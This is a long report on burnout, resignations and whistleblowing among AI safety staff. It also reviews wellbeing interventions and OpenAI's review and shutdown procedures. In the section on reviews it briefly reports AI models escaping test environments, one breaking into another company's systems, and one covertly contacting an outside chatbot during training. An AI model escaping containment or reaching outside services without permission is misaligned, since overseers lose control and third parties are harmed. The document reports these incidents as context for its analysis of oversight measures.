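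OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team within days of Leike's departure and moved its work into other research groups. Both of the team's leaders had already gone, so the closure can't have been their reason for leaving. Losing the leaders and then the team may have been harder for the remaining members than either loss alone, but Leike's statement gives no evidence about them. In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded a team that advised on readiness for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left because he wanted more independence and thought he could have more influence from outside the industry. In February 2026 the company closed its small Mission Alignment team, reassigned the members, and called the change a routine reorganisation.

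### Sharma and Coxon at Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team until February 2026, published a farewell letter very different in tone from Leike's posts. He wrote that he had achieved what he wanted at the company, and listed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that he had helped put into use. He doesn't seem to have left because he thought his safety work had no effect.

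Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* quotes the researcher's remark that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He had seen this in himself and in the company, where people "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He felt that the world was in peril from several connected crises, of which AI was only one. He wanted to write, perhaps to study poetry, and to act with full integrity.

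This could describe moral distress, but Sharma named no decision that went against his judgement, so a reader can't tell whether anyone prevented him from doing what he thought was right. He also didn't say that the pressure had made him ill. Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety.

Jacob Coxon, who was not on the safety staff, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he was 27, had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and was leaving the industry. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, so his work made models more capable.

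Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly", in a statement quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing because they believed nobody else would act as responsibly, which is the "someone worse" argument. He asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". He also reported that executives and senior researchers expressed more fear in private than in the press, according to posts reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026).

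Coxon clarified the charge of irresponsibility in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but feared that it would have to, because a company under pressure to race will cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead. Bandura's account of moral justification includes exaggerating an adversary's threat, so Coxon may have observed this mechanism at Anthropic. However, his wording was tentative ("sometimes feels like"), and he had been at the company for only four months.

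Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which is good evidence that he meant what he wrote. He still owned shares in OpenAI. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that sceptics see AI companies' warnings as a way to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon had no obvious reason to advertise Anthropic, since he had just given up his shares in it.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts the story for another reason. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he alleges that Coxon already held these fears before he joined either company and timed his exit with the help of like-minded activists, though Goertzel thinks the fear seems heartfelt. If the allegation is true, Coxon's resignation is weak evidence that working at an AI company makes people afraid. It would still be evidence of what his colleagues believed,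 and two of them publicly confirmed much of what he said about their beliefs.

Neither company immediately answered Huamani's request for comment. Anthropic later told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and on September 13 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a CNN interview that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. Paddo points out that the two men proposed different remedies. Coxon suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, whereas Amodei had just published an essay saying that slowing the pace of development did not mean halting training. On the day of the interview, paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", which may turn out to be right, but it was too early to tell.

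### The reasons they gave

| | Exhaustion | Loss of trust in the employer | Disagreement about risk | More could be done outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | Not reported | Yes, over priorities and resources | Yes, he wanted far more preparation for future models | He continued the work at a competitor |
| Kokotajlo | Not reported | Yes, his main reason | Yes, he expected a shift to safety research | He wanted to be free to speak |
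| Sharma | Not reported | Partly, but he included himself in the criticism | Not a stated reason | Yes, through writing |
| Coxon | Not reported | Yes, over where the race would lead | With OpenAI's staff on the stakes, with Anthropic on the response | He called publicly for different conditions |

None of the four people in the table gave burnout as a reason for resigning. All four described a conflict between their values and what their employer was doing or might soon do. Maslach and Leiter count this kind of conflict among the causes of burnout, but people can experience it without burning out. Only Leike said his own safety work had become harder to do.

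The public may also remember these four for reasons unrelated to how typical they are. Paddo reports that Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, compared with about 6 million for Leike's and 1 million for Sharma's. Paddo thinks Coxon reached so many people because colleagues confirmed what he wrote. It could also have helped that the *Wall Street Journal* had published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before his thread, and that both companies had recently disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments.

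### Researchers who stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger personally estimated the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it is unlikely to have chosen that admission as advertising.

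Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that current methods can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but can't robustly align them. He does safety research there because he hopes to reduce the chance of extinction. He thinks developers carry on despite the danger partly because they believe less responsible competitors would otherwise win, and partly for commercial reasons. Someone who used the argument about competitors only to feel better would be tempted to leave out the commercial reasons. But Marks didn't say what would make him leave, so readers can't tell how far his reason for working at Anthropic depends on what the company does.

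Coxon, Hubinger and Marks all believe that AI could kill everyone, so their views of the danger don't explain why Coxon left and the other two stayed. Their jobs may help explain it. If better models bring the danger closer, a pretraining researcher who leaves slows model development slightly, while a safety researcher who leaves removes some protection. The same belief can therefore be a reason for Coxon to leave and for Marks to stay.

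This is less simple in practice. Anthropic could replace a pretraining researcher within weeks, and then Coxon's absence would slow nothing and only his public warning would matter. A safety researcher's work may also help sell the models it makes safer. A critic at Chat GPT Is Eating the World asked whether Coxon would have done more good by raising his concerns internally, unless Anthropic was ignoring him completely. That would usually be the better course for a fault in one model, but Coxon objected to a race between companies, which his manager could not have ended even by agreeing with him.

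Leike resigned but urged his former colleagues to change OpenAI's culture. Many employees try to change their companies' culture without resigning. In July 2026 more than 1,100 staff at leading AI companies signed a petition for a way to pace AI development deliberately, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), and Nolan put the number at over 1,300 by September. Marks, who signed it, wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down". Public resignations are rare by comparison, so they are a poor guide to how many employees are worried.

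### People who leave or stay quietly

The four public statements don't mention exhaustion, but this is weak evidence of how often exhaustion makes people leave. People who resign have good reasons not to mention it. A researcher who warns of catastrophe and adds that she has been having panic attacks makes her warning easier for critics to dismiss, and perhaps makes her next employer hesitate. Someone who is worn out may also have no warning to give and no energy to write a statement.

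Accounts given in confidence or much later are more revealing on this point. Dave, the ethics worker who left his company because of the stress, spoke under a pseudonym. Margaret Mitchell spoke openly about her breakdowns at Google more than a year after the company fired her.

The views of those who stay quietly are even harder to learn. Some are content, some need the salary or a visa, and some have stopped expecting anyone to listen. Briefly quotes an internal survey at Anthropic in which one employee wrote that each day's work felt like an effort to "put myself out of a job". None of the four resignation statements mentions that worry. The employee could raise it without being asked about it because the survey allowed people to answer in their own words.

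## What organisations have done and what is known of the results

The easiest way for an employer to help a strained employee is to pay for someone to talk to. Much of the help offered to people in AI safety and ethics is of this kind, which supports the person without changing the job. A few AI companies have also changed how they review their models, and California now protects some safety staff who report a danger. Hardly anyone has measured how these steps affect AI staff, so most of the evidence comes from doctors, office workers and corporate whistleblowers.

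### Counselling, leave and wellbeing programmes

Margaret Mitchell took medical leave from Google, and staff at the UK's AI Security Institute have used leave and counselling. Leave should relieve exhaustion, but Marta would come back to the same unanswered reports.

*Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions* (2024), by William Fleming of Oxford University, uses survey answers from 46,336 workers at 233 British organisations. It compares people who had used resilience training, mindfulness classes, wellbeing apps and similar workplace programmes with colleagues who had not. Participants were no better off, except that volunteering seemed to do people some good.

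Fleming's data come from one point in time, so the programmes could have worked without his detecting it. If the people who signed up started at 5.5 on a ten-point wellbeing scale, their colleagues were at 6, and the programme added half a point, both groups would score 6 in a later survey. A randomised trial avoids this problem because the two groups start alike. National Elf Service's *MoodGym no better than informational websites according to new workplace RCT* describes one among depressed employees of BT, Transport for London and the National Health Service. Researchers assigned 318 of them to a six-week online course in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), with a weekly phone call, and gave the others a list of five ordinary health websites. The course did no better than the websites.

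MacLellan (2026) found slightly more encouraging results for self-guided CBT apps, which may have improved workers' wellbeing at work. But 58 percent of the follow-up data were missing, and people who stop answering surveys about an app have often stopped using it.

### Rethink Wellbeing's therapy groups

Rethink Wellbeing, a Dutch charity founded in 2023, runs online CBT groups for people committed to doing a lot of good. The programme lasts 12 weeks and takes four to five hours a week, including a 90-minute meeting with four to six peers and a trained volunteer, and practice between sessions. Grants fund it, so participants only leave a deposit. More than 230 people have taken part, including employees of the Center for AI Safety. The charity's operations lead has said AI safety will be among its main priorities for the next round.

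She has also said that the programme can raise productivity by four to eight hours a week. This is the provider's own figure, based on participants' self-reports. In the 2023 pilot, Rethink Wellbeing found a gain of about nine hours among 42 people. Its *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists’ impact* reports a gain of eight hours in 2024, which the charity calls an extra workday.

Participants worked 2.7 hours of that workday as extra time each week. The charity derived the other 5.2 hours from participants' ratings of themselves as about 19 percent more productive while working. The average covers only the 48 people, out of 59 who started, who finished and filled in the last survey. If the other 11 gained nothing, the combined figure drops from 7.9 hours to 6.4, and the extra time worked drops from 2.7 to 2.2.

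The bigger problem is that nobody knows how the participants would have done without the programme. People tend to look for help when they feel worst, and many would have improved anyway. This matters especially for people who swing between frantic work and collapse, as some therapists' clients in this field do. Someone who joins just after a collapse will probably be doing more work after 12 weeks, whatever happens in the group.

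The charity Rethink Wellbeing planned a randomised trial with about 150 people for 2024, but participants in that year's programme were still placed in the format they preferred. In its 2026 call for applicants, the charity mentions a pre-registered, controlled trial but acknowledges that the trial had neither randomisation nor an untreated group, so the results are "within-person changes and not causal estimates". A paper on the results is under review at a journal. The charity also says the changes are about as large as those in randomised trials of similar programmes. This comparison is weaker support than it sounds, because randomised trials subtract the untreated group's improvement, which a before-and-after study cannot do.

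Extra working hours are also an odd sign of success for people whose most common complaint is that they can't switch off. An extra 2.7 hours could be recovery for someone who had been too low to work, but a relapse for someone who already worked every evening. In 2023, a reader raised the concern that participants might feel obliged to become more productive. The charity's programme manager agreed that basing one's worth on output is bad for mental health, but said that some people don't feel they deserve help for their own sake and are drawn in by the promise of getting more done. That may well be true, but it would be more useful to know how participants' exhaustion changed.

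### Empty appointment books and long waiting lists

Directories such as the Effective Altruism Mental Health Navigator list therapists and coaches who know this community. One coach, who has worked there for nearly five years, counted 80 providers in the directory and 122 members of an online channel for coaches and therapists. Outside the community's conferences, he had received perhaps a dozen inquiries from its members, and fewer than half became clients. He concluded that there were enough professionals but that the people who needed them were not contacting them.

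But more than 350 people applied for Rethink Wellbeing's first programme, after little advertising. Cost may explain the difference, since coaching or therapy typically costs $100 to $200 an hour and the groups are free or cheap. People may also prefer to talk to others in the same position. In a survey that Rethink Wellbeing cites, more than 60 percent of effective altruists preferred peer groups, and 74 percent said their needs were at best partly met. The coach also describes his practice as low-pressure, so his inquiries are a rough guide to what busier therapists see. One person who had looked for a therapist through the directories didn't find them very helpful, which suggests that listing many therapists doesn't ensure that people find a suitable one.

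Peer groups can provide support without discussing feelings. A commenter from another safety-critical industry described working groups where people responsible for the same problem at different companies regularly compared what they were seeing. The groups existed to solve technical problems, but the commenter also no longer felt alone with a difficult safety issue. Such groups could suit evaluators who distrust anything resembling therapy, although confidentiality agreements would limit what they could tell one another.

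Funders have begun to invite such projects. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has a call for proposals that could cover them, and a smaller effective altruism fund currently pays for Rethink Wellbeing's groups. Advocates argue that the field should spend millions of dollars on the problem because strain may be reducing its output by 6 or 7 percent. That estimate came from a rough calculation by an AI model, which the person who published it had only skimmed. A funder would learn more by paying for the randomised trial that has been missing since 2024. The groups had far more applicants than places, at least in the first year, so a lottery could decide who went first, and those waiting could serve as the control group.

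### Trials with doctors

Doctors have taken part in many more burnout trials than any other profession similar to AI safety and ethics practitioners. *Individual-Focused Interventions for Physician Burnout* (Khan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) pooled six studies of mindfulness courses, coaching and peer discussion groups, with 585 doctors in total. Exhaustion fell by 5.56 points on a scale from 0 to 54.

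That figure depends heavily on a mindfulness course for 70 doctors that had no control group. In this kind of pooling, a study's weight is inversely proportional to the square of its confidence interval's width. The pooled interval extends 1.12 points either side of the average and the mindfulness study's extends 1.40, so the study has (1.12 / 1.40)², or 64 percent, of the weight. (This assumes that the study's results for exhaustion and depersonalisation are swapped in the text, since the published intervals make no sense otherwise.) Exhaustion fell by 6.77 points in that study, which leaves an average of (5.56 − 0.64 × 6.77) / 0.36, or about 3.4 points, for the other five. Khan and colleagues report falls of only 0.5 to 1.3 points for four of those five, so even 3.4 may be too high.

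One of the trials measured problems that AI safety workers also report. It gave 50 female doctors in training six months of online group coaching and compared them with 51 others. The coached doctors had fewer impostor feelings and were kinder to themselves, but their scores for burnout and moral injury did not change significantly. Coaching may therefore suit the many AI safety workers with impostor feelings but do little for those ashamed of what their employer released.

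Changes to the workplace seem to reduce burnout more than programmes for individuals do. In a 2017 meta-analysis of 19 controlled studies, Maria Panagioti and colleagues found that programmes aimed at doctors themselves lowered burnout by 0.18 standard deviations, while changes to the organisation, such as lighter schedules or more say in decisions, lowered it by 0.45. In the last week of testing, Marta's exhaustion score was 4.2 in a group with a standard deviation of 1.2. Effects of this size would lower her score to 4.0 or 3.7, so she would still be Overextended in either case, because the boundary for a high score was 3.1.

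The comparison is indirect, because different hospitals tried different things. *Incidence and Factors Associated with Burnout in Anesthesiology* notes that most of the measures Panagioti's team found were aimed at doctors, so fewer studies support the larger effect found for organisational changes. However, a few of the meta-analyses covered in *Wellness*, a review for emergency doctors, also conclude that organisational changes do at least as much as personal ones. In Israel, resilience workshops during the pandemic gave emergency doctors limited benefit, and *Emergency medicine physician burnout before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* suggests that one reason may have been that nothing else about the job changed.

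*How effective are organizational-level interventions in improving the psychosocial work environment* (Aust, Møller and colleagues, 2023) drew together 52 reviews covering 957 studies of changes to working conditions. It rated the evidence that such changes affect burnout as strong, meaning that good reviews agreed and many of the studies had control groups, not that the effect was large. There was also strong evidence that letting people influence their own working hours improved work-life balance, and moderate evidence that giving them more control over their tasks could improve health. Results for leadership training were contradictory, so they don't clearly support proposals to train managers better as a remedy in AI safety. Evidence on whether any of these changes help keep staff was low or inconclusive. More than half of the reviews dealt only with health care, so the results may not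 apply to people who rarely see what their work achieves.

### Reviews and the power to stop a model

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of how it handles a model from training to public release. The company had tightened its rules after a research model escaped its test environment in July and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI adopted the measures to make its models safer and did not present them as help for its staff, but several of them change things that safety staff elsewhere complain about.

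日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, describes OpenAI's procedure. A model moves from research to employee use to public use, and needs a safety review before each move. An internal Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions, and a board committee oversees them. A central system called the Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Any employee can propose disclosing an incident to the public, and the advisory group settles disagreements.

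Reviewing a model before employees start using it leaves the company more time to fix faults than the last-minute tests that red-teamers in China described. It also sets a date on which somebody has to look at the evaluator's results. Some ethics staff want earlier reviews too.

In September 2026, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Unlike Marta, an employee whose tests contributed to that decision can point to a time when safety concerns changed a release.

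Evaluators still only advise. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which the company's leaders can approve or reject. The board's committee, chaired by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, has more power. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) describes a panel of four that can halt a release. That should reassure evaluators if their findings reach the panel intact, but much less if a manager summarises them first.

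The 35 seconds cover only the time the system takes to carry out a stop order, not who may give the order or how long that person hesitates. On September 20, OpenAI's monitoring noticed within 15 minutes that a model in training had found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. A person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the job two and a half hours after that. The staff may have needed that time to understand the problem. If they spent it looking for someone senior enough to approve a halt, a faster shutdown mechanism wouldn't have helped.

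New safeguards also create work. OpenAI now monitors all of its frontier models' research activity, and the system calls in security staff when a model reaches the internet. In the job demands-resources model, being on call is a demand, and it falls on the same people who gain influence from the reviews. The monitoring also takes 20 percent of computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

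OpenAI wants to go further. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. A full safety case, an evidence-based argument that a risk is acceptable, is still an aspiration. It would make reports like Marta's harder to leave unopened, because somebody would need them to write the case, but it could also pressure her to write favourable ones.

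Studies from health care give some reason to hope that these measures would reduce burnout. Lai and colleagues describe a study in which workers who felt that their organisation represented employees' concerns had lower burnout scores and were less inclined to leave. This is a correlation, and burnout may make people feel less heard. Aust and colleagues found that giving workers more control tended to have better results when the employer did it for the workers' wellbeing, and that changes made for economic reasons tended to harm health. OpenAI acted for neither reason. The company could find out how the new reviews affect its staff by giving them the burnout inventory, preferably with an outside body holding the answers.

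Nobody seems to have tested whether giving safety staff a formal veto over releases reduces burnout. A veto would probably make a safety lead's work feel less futile but also make her more anxious. She would gain control, but she would have to answer for every launch she allowed. If she blocked one, she could never prove to colleagues who lost their bonuses that it would have caused harm.

### Limits on disturbing work

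For red-teamers and reviewers of harmful content, employers can rotate staff between tasks, cap the hours they spend on the worst material, or hire more people. The main evidence for limits is a correlation Zhang and colleagues found between poor sleep and long unbroken stretches of such work, which suggests that breaks may matter as well as total hours. A company with 40 hours of abusive material to review each week could give all of it to one person or ten hours to each of four. Splitting the work does less harm overall if harm rises steeply with exposure, but it exposes more people who could be harmed if some suffer from even a few hours.

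Organisations can also change the material itself. In 2019, Sowmya Karunakaran and Rashmi Ramakrishnan tested this with content reviewers at Google by showing them greyscale or blurred images. Greyscale reduced the emotional impact, and full blurring made the job harder. This approach doesn't help red-teamers who work with text.

Aust and colleagues' results on working hours suggest letting testers choose when they do this work and when they stop. A contractor paid by the task may not be able to afford that choice, so a limit on exposure would also have to protect her pay.

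### Protection for people who object

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign this agreement. Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known of the clause, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Within a week OpenAI told former employees that it would not take back their vested shares, and released them from the promise unless the company had also promised not to criticise them.

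A threat that the company never carried out could still keep people quiet, and their silence could mislead those who remained. If ten worried colleagues leave and none says why, the eleventh may conclude that the others weren't worried and that she is overly anxious.

That June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body, to support open criticism, and not to punish employees who go public after other routes have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because those laws focus on illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that worried them came from legal conduct.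 All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, which suggests they feared for their jobs.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. The employees must have reasonable cause for what they report, and they can go to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with the authority to deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

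She might qualify. The law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and a catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. An attack on a water utility could cause that much harm. Tomás doesn't qualify, because he is a contractor. An ethics worker who reports a biased hiring tool would have to rely on other laws, and a pretraining researcher like Jacob Coxon probably would too. The law also doesn't protect statements to the press, though the open letter had asked for them to be protected when made as a last resort.

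SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the catastrophic risks defined in this law and the "systemic" risks defined in the European Union's AI Act. An employee who sees a manager skip a procedure promised in such a document may have a breach to report. But if the procedure lets executives read her objection and overrule it, they do not breach it by doing so.

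Experience with corporate fraud suggests that legal protection may not be enough. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person was fired, quit under duress or had their duties significantly changed. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where a whistleblower can receive a share of the money the government recovers, and 14 percent elsewhere. SB 53 lets employees who win in court recover their legal fees but offers no reward. It also can't make another company hire them, and because the field has only a handful of large employers, they may still fear after a lawsuit that they will never work in it again.

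### Money, fear and moral disengagement

An engineer who is afraid of losing her shares may stay silent about a release she still believes is wrong, which is close to moral distress. Or she may come to believe that the release is fine and so have nothing to say. This is more comfortable, and it is how fear leads to moral disengagement. Legal protection should help almost at once in the first case. In the second, it can help only if she starts to question the release again, and she has no particular reason to because she no longer feels that anything is wrong.

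In *Situational Moral Disengagement*, Kish-Gephart, Detert and colleagues (2014) argued that a chance of personal gain leads people to disengage morally, and looked for things that counteract it. When the gain was moderate, reminding people of the harm to others made them less likely to disengage. When it was large, conscientious people were less likely to disengage than others. A company could easily provide such reminders, for example by beginning every release meeting with the evaluator's worst finding. But an employee's shares in a leading AI company can be worth more than a house, so the result for moderate gains may not apply there.

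In 2024, OpenAI changed its policy so that people no longer risked losing shares they had already earned. Staff who hold shares still have a financial incentive to favour shipping products, because the shares gain value when products ship and may lose it when they don't. A company could weaken this incentive by paying its safety staff in cash or in shares of a fund that owns many companies, but that would make their jobs less attractive than those of the engineers whose work they check.

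In Bandura's 1975 experiment, volunteers punished less harshly when each decided alone. This suggests another approach, in which a release procedure names one person who has read the evaluator's report and accepts responsibility for going ahead. OpenAI's procedure instead spreads the decision across an advisory group that recommends, leaders who decide and a committee that oversees them. More reviewers will probably catch more faults, but they also give everyone involved a respectable way to attribute the decision to the committee. Both effects could occur in the same company, and a study that counted only the faults would miss the second.

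Nobody has published a trial of any method for reducing moral disengagement among AI staff. SB 53 could have provided a natural experiment, since it changed the legal position of some employees and not others on a date none of them chose. That would have required questioning employees in 2025, before the law took effect.

### Which causes the measures reach

| Cause | Measures that could affect it | Evidence that they help |
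|---|---|---|
| Overwork before releases | Leave, more staff, influence over hours | Strong for work-life balance in other occupations (Aust and colleagues) |
| Impostor feelings and guilt | Coaching, therapy groups | One trial with doctors for impostor feelings (Khan and colleagues), before-and-after data for Rethink Wellbeing |
| Disturbing material | Rotation, limits on hours, altered images | Correlations, and one test of grey images |
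| Reports that nobody answers | Early reviews, guaranteed replies, a veto | Moderate for control over tasks in other occupations |
| Fear of punishment for objecting | Release from non-disparagement terms, SB 53 | Whistleblowers elsewhere often suffered anyway |
| Profit from not objecting | Reminders of harm, pay in cash | One set of studies on reminders, none on pay |

A therapy group won't get Marta's reports answered, but it may help her if she has begun to blame herself for being ignored.

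Several causes of strain are missing from the table because nobody appears to have tackled them. None of the measures listed gives people on three-month fellowships a job afterwards, so the newcomers with the least security get meditation and peer support at best. No company has published a plan to relieve women and minorities of the extra, unofficial work of raising ethical concerns. Even with a perfect review procedure, an evaluator can't know whether the disaster she worked to prevent would have happened. No single employer can end the race between companies that led Coxon to leave Anthropic.
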